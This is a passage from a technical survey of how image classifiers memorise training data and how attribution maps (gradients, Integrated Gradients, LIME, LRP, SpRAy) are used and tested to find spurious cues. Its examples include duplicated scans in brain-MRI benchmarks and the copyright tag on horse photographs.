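where $w_t$ are the weights at step $t$. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Suppose a cow on grass gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99 after four rounds of training, and a cow on a beach gets 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.99. Both end with the same loss, but their totals are about 0.8 and 4.8. A network usually learns an image late if the other images do not help it to get the label right, and such images are also the ones that it has to memorise.

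An earlier method, from Garg, Ravikumar and Roy's *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measures the curvature of the loss under small pixel changes and averages it over training. Ravikumar and colleagues compared both methods with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Estimate | CIFAR-100, all images | CIFAR-100, 5,000 most memorised | ImageNet, all images | ImageNet, 50,000 most memorised |
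|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the end of training | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Loss curvature | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Cumulative loss | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Ravikumar and colleagues emphasise a different measure, cosine similarity, which is 0.94 for cumulative loss on the most memorised ImageNet images. But cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers that don't vary much, so the correlation of 0.21 is more informative. Correlations usually fall when images have similar scores, as the most memorised ones do. Even so, cumulative loss seems good at finding the group of memorised images but poor at ranking them within it.

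Cumulative loss takes almost no extra compute, because training computes the losses anyway. Ravikumar and colleagues report that it takes about four orders of magnitude less compute than Feldman and Zhang's method, and about 14 times less than curvature. When they gave random wrong labels to between 1% and 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, cumulative loss separated the mislabelled images from the rest with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99.

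The same researchers have since proposed a method that adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues report that it is about ten times faster than cumulative loss, partly because training can stop early. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) computes a score from a single saved network and can also score images outside the training set.

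Another simple option is to record when the network learns each image. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* uses the point after which an image stays correctly classified until the end of training, and reports that this closely follows Feldman and Zhang's estimates. The first time the network gets an image right is much less useful. In Ravikumar and colleagues' test with wrong labels, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, perhaps because a network can get an image right once and then wrong again. Carlini and colleagues had also rejected ordering images by learning time, because the order changed with the network's design.

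*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) saves computation by removing only the hardest 5% of training images, assuming that networks memorise the others very little. That would be a poor assumption for CIFAR-100, where 36% of the images had memorisation scores above 0.25.

All of these estimate how hard an image is to learn, and an image can be hard because it contradicts a spurious cue. If a network relies on grass to recognise cows, an image of a cow on a beach will have a high loss for much of training. If many such images are at the top of the list, an investigator learns something about the cue as well as about memorisation.

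### Which parts of an image a network memorises

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) adapted feature attribution to memorisation. They worked mainly with text but also tried the method on CIFAR-10. For an image, the resulting map shows how much each part contributed to the image's memorisation score, rather than to a prediction.

They first estimate memorisation without retraining, using an influence function:

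$$\mathcal{M}(z) = -\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x;\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $z$ is the image $x$ with its label $y$, $\hat\theta$ the trained weights, $L$ the loss and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The formula approximates how much the probability of the correct label would fall if the image counted slightly less in training. Zheng and Jiang then consider replacing the image in training with an uninformative input. Using the gradients along a straight path from that input to the real image, they divide the effect of this replacement into a sum with one term for each part of the image.

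For CIFAR-10, they sampled 10,000 training images, extracted features with a pre-trained ResNet-50, and trained a small classifier on the features. Removing the highest-scoring images lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments.

Zheng and Jiang then made a map for the most memorised image in each class. One was a cat whose belly made it look like a frog, and the belly was the most memorised area. Another was a dog that looked like a horse. Its body had high scores, while its head, which was typical of a dog, had negative ones. They conclude that the classifier memorises the parts that make an image look like the wrong class.

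If that holds generally, the map of a cow on a beach should highlight the sand, and the maps of memorised images could help find spurious cues. However, the evidence consists of one image per class. Zheng and Jiang tested whether the maps are accurate by masking the highest-scoring parts and measuring how far the memorisation score fell, but they masked words, not pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that influence functions become less accurate in deep networks. Zheng and Jiang applied influence functions only to the small classifier, so the maps do not show what a full network would memorise.

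### Duplicates in brain-scan benchmarks

Memorisation can also inflate a test score if the test set contains copies of the training images. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, looked for such copies in three public collections of MRI scans for training brain-tumour classifiers.

They shrank each scan to 64 × 64 grey pixels, subtracted its mean brightness and scaled the result to unit length. Multiplying two of these scans pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives their correlation, which is 1 for identical scans and does not change if one copy is brighter or has more contrast. They counted a test scan as leaked if its correlation with any training scan was at least 0.98.

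In the most widely used collection, Nickparvar, 460 of the 1,600 test scans (28.8%) had a near-twin in the training set. Raising the similarity threshold to 0.995 still left 432, so the result hardly depends on the threshold. In a second collection, SARTAJ, 65.7% of the test scans had a near-twin in the training set, and 22.3% were identical to a training file. About 83% of SARTAJ was also in Nickparvar, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other is not testing on independent data.

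Vangala and colleagues ran the same search on a collection of chest X-rays as a control and found no duplicates. A perceptual hash, a common alternative that reduces each image to a 64-bit code, flagged 93% of the X-ray test images as leaked. Medical scans of the same body part look so similar that their codes often nearly match.

Two scans can also come from the same patient without being duplicates. The Nickparvar files do not identify patients, but some of the scans came from an older public release that does. That release contains 3,064 scans from only 233 patients. Vangala and colleagues traced 201 of the Nickparvar test scans to it but couldn't check the other 1,399. They found that 192 of the 201 (95.5%) came from patients who also had scans in the training set.

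The collection also has a strong spurious cue, because the scans without tumours came from a different source than those with tumours. A simple model given only file properties, such as file size and image dimensions, distinguished scans with tumours from those without at a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.959, compared with 0.989 for the best network. Networks are not given file properties, but the pixels may contain other traces of the source.

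Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network, three times each, to classify scans as healthy or as showing one of three types of tumour. When they removed the 460 leaked scans from the test set, the average balanced accuracy rose by 0.009, although they had expected it to fall. The best network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 0.950 before and after the removal, while the weakest, a small hand-designed network, went from 0.589 to 0.622. On 559 SARTAJ scans that were not in Nickparvar, scores were 0.030 lower on average than on the official test set.

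They conclude that memorisation does not explain the networks' performance on the leaked scans. They tested this only indirectly, by removing the leaked scans from the test set rather than retraining the networks without the near-twins. The leaked scans may be harder than the others, and memorisation may have made up for the difficulty. The small network's results suggest this, because its score rose from 0.589 to 0.622 without the leaked scans, so it must have been right on only about 51% of them.

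Vangala and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty of the leaked scans with two models that had not trained on any of these collections. The leaked scans were easier for one model by 3.5 points and harder for the other by 10.1 points, so their relative difficulty remains unclear.

Even so, the result rules out perfect memorisation. ConvNeXt-T got about 5% of the 460 leaked scans wrong, although it had trained on near-copies of most or all of them. If it had classified them all correctly, removing them would have lowered its accuracy by two points, to about 93%.

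### Do equal attribution maps rule out memorisation?

Vangala and colleagues also used attribution maps to support their conclusion. They reason that a network doesn't need anatomical evidence to label a scan it has memorised, so memorised scans should have different maps. They measured how much of the attribution fell outside the brain, and found 29.1% for leaked scans and 28.1% for the others.

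But a network that has memorised a scan could well recognise it by the anatomy. The outline of a particular tumour or the folds of a particular brain would identify a scan very reliably, and a map would then highlight the brain. In Zheng and Jiang's examples, the most memorised areas were the cat's belly and the dog's body, not the background.

The averages could also hide memorisation that affected only some of the leaked scans. The figures varied widely between scans, with standard deviations of 19.4 points for leaked scans and 14.9 for the others. If the averages cover all 1,600 test scans, the difference between them is 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 1.0. If the network had memorised a fifth of the leaked scans, and these had 10 points more attribution outside the brain, the average for leaked scans would rise by only 2 points, which is consistent with the data. The larger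 spread among the leaked scans might be a sign that they include both memorised and unmemorised scans, though it could have other causes.

Finally, the comparison group may also be affected by memorisation. Most of the scans that Vangala and colleagues could trace came from patients who were also in the training set, so the network may recognise patients in both groups. Equal maps are therefore weak evidence against memorisation. In both groups, over a quarter of the attribution falls outside the brain, which is consistent with the networks using traces of the source.

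### From duplicates to retraining

Duplicate images can inflate the test score and hide memorisation, so a developer should look for them first. This means comparing every test image with every training image, and the training images with each other. Trying several similarity thresholds helps, as does running the search on a dataset known to have no duplicates. If two copies have different labels, at least one label is wrong. For medical images, all scans from one patient should go into the same part of the split. If the files don't identify patients, the original release of the dataset may identify them.

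The next step is to score the training images. Recording each image's loss during an ordinary training run is enough for a first ranking. To estimate the scores of the top-ranked images better, the developer can train perhaps 100 networks on random 70% subsets of the training set. These networks should start from new weights, or at least from weights not trained on the same images.

Someone who knows the field should then inspect the images with the highest scores, alongside a random sample from the same classes. Some will be mislabelled, and others will be ambiguous, or rare but valid. If many of the high-scoring images lack a feature that most of the class shares, such as grass, the network may be relying on that feature.

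The last step is to retrain several times without the suspicious images and compare the results with those of networks trained without the same number of random images. If test accuracy falls further than it does for the random removals, the suspicious images were useful and should stay. If it rises, they were probably harmful.

Leaked test images need a different comparison, in which the developer keeps them in the test set, removes their near-duplicates and any other scans of the same patients from the training set, and retrains the network. If accuracy on the leaked scans falls from 95% to 80%, about 15 percentage points depended on having seen the same scans or patients in training, minus any loss caused by training on fewer images.

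## Making an attribution map and checking that it reflects the model

Retraining shows which training images a prediction depends on, while feature attribution concerns the image being classified. A network computes a score $S(x)$ for every class, then converts the scores into probabilities. An attribution method takes the network, an image $x$ and a class, and returns a number for each pixel or region.

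### Methods based on gradients

The input gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $i$ gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. Maps of this gradient often look like scattered dots, because a deep network's score can change erratically with small changes to the pixels. They can also miss important evidence because of saturation. If a tag already has its full effect on the score, making it slightly brighter barely changes the score, so the gradient at its pixels is close to zero.

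SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the image:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}(x+g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used 50 copies of the image, with noise equal to 10% of the range of pixel values. This takes 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Too much noise can hide a small cue such as thin lettering.

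Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. It starts from a baseline image $\bar x$, often all black, gradually fades in the real image, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A program approximates the integral with tens or hundreds of steps. The attributions add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$, a property called completeness. The typical failure comes from the factor $(x_i-\bar x_i)$, which is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a black border around a scan gets no attribution, even if the network relies on it heavily.

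Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are grids that record where the network has detected each of its learned patterns. If $A^k$ is the grid for pattern $k$ and has $Z$ cells, the method computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as a gradient, but its map is coarse. In a standard ResNet, an image of 224 × 224 pixels produces a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a block 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM can show that a cue is in the corner of an X-ray, but it may not separate a small tag from the shoulder beside it. It also discards evidence against the class, because it sets negative values to zero.

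Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron $i$ has output $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, a common rule gives it the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\epsilon + \sum_{i'} a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number with the same sign as the sum, to prevent division by zero. LRP needs only one backward pass, but the user has to choose a rule for each type of layer, and different rules give different maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, cite a proof that this rule gives the gradient multiplied by the input if the network uses only ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and has no constant terms. Black pixels then get zero, as with Integrated Gradients. A well-known cue that researchers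 found with LRP is a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give as a standard example.

### Methods that alter the image

Occlusion does not need gradients. The investigator covers a patch $R$, usually with grey, and records how far the score falls:

$$\phi_R = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered}).$$

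A 32-pixel-wide square patch that moves in steps of 8 pixels has 625 positions in a 224-by-224 image, so the map takes 625 runs of the network. Each value is easy to interpret because it is the change in the score when that patch is covered. But if two patches each supply enough evidence, covering only one of them doesn't change the score. The grey square used to cover a patch can also affect the score by itself, because the training images contained no grey squares.

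LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers many patches at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and runs the network on each altered image. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of superpixels that remain, by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2.$$

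Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is a list with a 1 for each superpixel that remains and a 0 for each grey one, and $f(z)$ is the network's probability for the class. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes images close to the original count more. The fitted weights $w$ are the attributions, and Ribeiro and colleagues show only the ten most important superpixels.

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception network. Because LIME samples at random, its results can change from one run to the next. They also depend on how the program divides the image into superpixels. The linear model that LIME fits cannot represent a network that responds to two superpixels only when they appear together.

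### The husky and the wolf

The most famous demonstration of LIME comes from the same paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether people would notice that it was bad. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from Inception. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

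Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning each saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier got a husky in snow and a wolf without snow wrong. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations of the predictions. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

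Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow themselves, though people sometimes retell this as the discovery of a flaw in a real system. No group of students looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the 13 extra students might have thought of snow anyway. The students also saw no explanations of a sound classifier, so the study didn't measure how often students suspect snow when the classifier ignores it. Later trials with planted cues included such comparisons.

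### The same cue in five maps

Whether a cue appears in an attribution map depends on the model, the image, and the attribution method. Suppose a model's score is $S = 0.3\,o + 0.9\,t$, where $o$ is 1 if the object is present and $t$ is 1 if a hospital tag is present.

| Method and image | Object | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, any image | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, both present, baseline with neither | 0.3 | 0.9 |
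| Integrated Gradients, tag absent, baseline with neither | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, both present, baseline with the tag | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, tag absent, baseline with the tag | 0.3 | −0.9 |

All five rows are correct. The gradient is the effect of a small change, which in a linear model is the same for every image. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the image and the baseline, and a tag that is in both or in neither contributes nothing to that difference. An investigator who examined only images without tags, with an empty baseline, would conclude that the model uses only the object. (For a linear model, Adebayo and colleagues give half of these Integrated Gradients values. That must be a slip, because the attributions in the second row would then add up to 0.6, while the score is 1.2.)

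The gradient here reveals that the model uses the tag, even in an image without one, but only because the model is linear. Let $t$ now be the strength of the tag, from 0 to 1. In a deep network, the tag might contribute $\max(0,\,1.8t-0.9)$, so a faint tag has no effect. A full-strength tag still contributes 0.9, but the gradient is zero in an image without a tag. Or the tag might contribute $\min(1.8t,\,0.9)$, which stops increasing at $t=0.5$. Then the gradient is zero even in an image with a full-strength tag, while Integrated Gradients still gives 0.9.

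Maps are harder still to interpret when features interact. Suppose that the score is 1 only if the object and the tag are both present ($S = o\,t$), or that either is enough ($S = o + t - o\,t$). For an image with both, the attributions are:

| | Both needed: object, tag | Either enough: object, tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

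Integrated Gradients gives the tag 0.5 in the model that needs both features and in the model where either is enough, although removing the tag would lower the score by 1 in the first and leave it unchanged in the second. The gradient and occlusion distinguish the two models, but their maps for the second are blank.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers attribution methods that are complete, give zero to features that never affect the score, and are linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions). It proves that any such method gives the gradient multiplied by $(x-\bar x)$, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model. For other models, its upper bound grows with the curvature of the score and the number of input values. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the bound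 is probably too loose to be useful for a deep network.

### Choosing a class, a baseline and a summary number

Most investigators explain the score of the class that the network predicted. If the prediction is wrong, it also helps to explain the difference between the scores of the predicted class and the correct one. Suppose a tag adds 0.9 to both the score for pneumonia and the score for fluid around the lungs. The tag has no effect on which score is higher, but a map for pneumonia would still highlight it. A map of the difference would leave it out.

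The baseline should be an image without the suspected cue. A black image works for a white tag but not for a black border. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the average training image and a blurred copy of the image as alternatives. If 80% of the training images have a tag, the average image contains a tag at 80% strength, and the attribution of a full tag in the linear example falls from 0.9 to 0.18. A blurred copy is a poor baseline for an image that is already blurry, because the two are nearly the same, so all the attributions are close to zero. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Trying two or three baselines is a simple way to find out whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

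To compare many images, an investigator can reduce each map to one number, such as the share of attribution outside the object:

$$\text{share outside} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin \text{object}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

In the linear example with both features present, this is 0.9/1.2, or 75%. Without the absolute values, positive and negative attributions in the background could cancel out.

The share of attribution outside the object also has to be compared with the share of the image that is background, since a map of pure noise would put about 60% of the attribution outside an object that fills 40% of the image. The 29% that Vangala and colleagues found outside the brain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of each scan lies outside the brain. A cue can also lie on top of the object. For example, a chest drain often crosses the lung, so a network that relied entirely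 on the drain could have a low share of attribution outside the lungs.

### Maps from random weights

An attribution map can look convincing but have little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to detect this. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it matched those labels on more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

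Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map with random weights as with trained ones. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, did too.

Adebayo and colleagues' results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how they compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible and the maps still resembled the originals in absolute value. But the signs of the attributions changed almost at once, so the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the image, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image. Showing positive and negative attributions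 in different colours is therefore safer than showing absolute values.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like those from guided backpropagation. They explained the similarity for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant in smooth regions and changes at edges.

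A method can pass these tests and still be wrong. For example, a method that turned the weights into meaningless dots would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed for interpretability, and reports that its maps changed a great deal when the model's weights were randomised layer by layer. This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights, though the paper takes it as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions.

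Failing the tests may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images and the task. In its experiments, each image contained two things, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that one, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. This set-up resembles the search for spurious cues, where an investigator wants to know which of two visible things the network uses. But many photographs show one large object in the centre, and for those the original result still counts against guided backpropagation. The plain gradient passed both versions of the test, so it is the safer choice.

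### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test checks a map against the network's behaviour. The investigator removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the score after each step. If the score falls much faster than it does when removing pixels in random order, the score depends on the pixels the map ranks highest. In the linear example, deleting the tag first lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.3, while deleting the object first lowers it only to 0.9, so a map that correctly ranks the tag first does better on the test.

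The main objection to deleting pixels is that it produces images unlike any in the training set, so the score may fall because of the holes rather than the missing evidence. One response is to delete the highest-ranked pixels from all the images, retrain the network and measure its accuracy. Because the new network has trained on images with holes, the holes themselves should no longer lower its accuracy.

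Retraining a network on images with the highlighted pixels deleted is a poor way to check a map that shows a spurious cue, such as a tag. Without the tags, the new network can learn to use the object, so its accuracy may hardly fall even though the original network relied on the tag and the map was right. Deleting the pixels without retraining at least tests the original network. To see whether the holes left by deletion are what changes the network's output, the investigator can fill them in several ways, for example with grey, blur and pixels from other images.

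An attribution method is easier to check on a model whose important features are known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This result is encouraging, but words are ready-made features, and the classifiers were much simpler than an image network.

### When methods disagree

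Investigators often make maps with several methods and trust what the maps have in common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the linear example with the tag absent, the gradient ranks the tag above the object and Integrated Gradients ranks it below. Both rankings are correct because the two methods measure different things. Agreement can also be misleading, because LRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are so closely related that they may share the same error. Agreement between a gradient method and occlusion is better evidence, because occlusion measures the score directly. If Integrated Gradients highlights a tag and occlusion does not, the network may have other evidence that is sufficient without the tag.

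Maps can also differ between two networks trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (here meaning that it ranks every pair of features). The proof uses the fact that equally good models can use different features. If grass and cows nearly always appear together, one network may rely more on the grass and another more on the cow, so no single ranking is right for both. A developer who retrains a classifier should therefore make new maps.

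### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what can be inferred from an attribution map. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, a feature can have the same attribution in two models whose scores respond in opposite ways to small changes in it. In the worst case, any rule for inferring the response from the attribution has a true positive rate and a true negative rate that add up to at most 1, which is no better than random guessing.

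Three models that respond to a tag in different ways show how this can happen.

| How the score changes as the tag gets stronger | Attribution, baseline without a tag | Effect of fading the tag slightly | Attribution, baseline with the tag at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 0.9 | 0.9 | Score falls | 0.18 |
| Reaches 0.9 halfway, then stays there | 0.9 | No change | 0 |
| Rises to 1.2 at 80%, then falls to 0.9 | 0.9 | Score rises | −0.3 |

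With the usual baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the tag an attribution of 0.9 in all three models. With a baseline closer to the image, the attributions differ between the models, but they no longer measure the effect of removing the tag completely. A linear model can only produce the steady rise, so the theorems do not apply to linear models.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to identifying spurious features. In their experiments on image data, inferences about single pixels were close to random guessing.

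The theorems concern the worst case and may not describe a typical trained network. They also don't cover the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, though this does not make those methods reliable. A search for spurious cues usually concerns large changes to regions rather than small changes to single pixels. In all three models, removing the whole tag lowers the score by 0.9, exactly as the attribution indicates. This match is not guaranteed when features interact, as in the models where the tag received an attribution of 0.5 whether or not its removal mattered. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim.

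Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model repeatedly on inputs that can answer that question. Four runs, one for each combination of the object and tag being present or absent, would distinguish the model that needs both features from the one for which either is enough.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the requirements themselves and keep only linearity. In the simplest version of their alternative, a feature's attribution is the average score over all values of the other features. For an image with both features, the tag gets 0.5 if the model needs both and 1 if either is enough, so the method distinguishes these two cases, which Integrated Gradients does not. However, the tag also gets 1 if the model gives every image a score of 1. The method therefore can't distinguish a sufficient tag from an irrelevant one, which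 is a serious drawback for finding spurious cues.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more practical reply, accepting many such criticisms as guidance for research but not as a reason to stop using the methods. This seems right for finding cues if investigators treat a map as a source of suspicions to test. A false suspicion wastes only the time it takes to test it, but a missed cue does more damage because someone who trusts a map that shows nothing suspicious may not test any further.

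Recent evaluations suggest that missed cues are a real problem. Bacha and George report that ordinary attribution failed to expose small-patch shortcuts, which they found by tracing predictions back to regions of training images. Delzer and Bender grouped LRP maps to find cues, which worked badly when the features were complex or exceptions to the cue were very rare. They also found that correction methods based on explanations generally did better than others, though the most consistent one used altered images rather than attribution maps.

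### Cues without a place

Even a map that reflects the model perfectly can hide a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as blur, colour or the noise of a particular scanner. Suppose a score is 0.3 for the object plus 0.9 times the image's average brightness, perhaps because one hospital's scans are brighter. The object covers 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels and, for simplicity, every pixel has a brightness of 1. With a black baseline, each object pixel gets 0.3/5,000 + 0.9/50,176, or about 0.000078, and each background pixel gets about 0.000018.

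The map therefore shows a bright object on a dim background, although brightness accounts for three quarters of the score. The background receives 68% of the attribution but covers 90% of the image, which also makes the network appear to concentrate on the object. Occlusion would not reveal the reliance on brightness either, because blacking out a background patch 32 pixels wide would lower the score by only 0.018. If the 0.9 came from a tag of 400 pixels instead, each pixel would get 0.00225, and the tag would be by far the brightest part of the map.

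Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar example. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the prediction, because the tone is in all of them. To find such cues, an investigator has to alter the whole image, for example by removing the colour or adding blur, and measure how the score changes.

A map also shows where a cue is, but not which of its properties the model uses. A bright region on a cow's flank could mean that the network responds to the shape, the colour or the texture of the coat. The husky classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or another light background at the bottom of the picture. For a husky in snow, LIME would highlight the same superpixels whether the classifier had learned to detect snow or just pale ground. A photograph of a husky on pale sand would help to distinguish the two.

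## Searching a whole dataset for spurious cues

An attribution map explains only one prediction, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images. At five seconds per map, one person would need about 1,800 hours to look at them all. Checking a random sample is quicker but can miss a rare cue. Several methods therefore group similar maps and show people the groups, because a person could easily dismiss a bright spot in the corner of one map as noise, but much less easily if forty maps had the same spot.

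### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.) The method processes one class at a time:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
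2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the attribution in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave much the same results.
3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of maps (about six for 300 maps).
4. Find groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to other groups.
5. Look at the maps and photographs in each group.

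The fourth step uses spectral clustering. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix containing the number of links each map has. The method computes the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$, which are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $Lv = \lambda v$ has a nonzero solution $v$. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

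Suppose a class has six maps, three that highlight a horse and three that highlight a tag.

| Links between the six maps | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Each map linked to the two others of its kind | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The same, plus one link between the two kinds | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| Every map linked to every other | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |

Real groups usually have a few links between them, as in the second row. The second eigenvalue is then no longer zero, but the large jump after it still indicates two groups. In the third row, the jump comes after the first eigenvalue, so there is only one group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of $L$ whose eigenvalues can be compared between classes of different sizes, so an investigator can rank the classes by their second eigenvalue and start with the lowest.

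### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. They compared a deep network pre-trained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of edges in eight areas of the image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain the object above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

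About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same online collection and have a source tag, a line of copyright text at the bottom. The benchmark had been in use for almost a decade before anyone noticed the tag.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding, and two highlighted the tag. The network's maps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered them, probably because the tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects how similar two photographs are.

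The researchers then edited individual photographs. After they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag had almost no effect on the network. The same pattern appeared across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in photographs with the tag than in those without it, while the network's results were about the same for both.

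The researchers had already found the horse tag by reading maps one at a time, so it is not evidence that SpRAy can find unknown cues. The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, not a deep network, although people often cite the example in discussions of deep learning. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the deep network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has classes for zebras and sorrel horses. The Fisher vector classifier had only the small PASCAL dataset, and its division of the image into areas made it easy to learn that a certain pattern at the bottom left means "horse".

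### The borders of the aeroplane photographs

SpRAy found a new cue in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips above and below the picture. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane maps that highlighted these strips. The researchers had already inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this cue.

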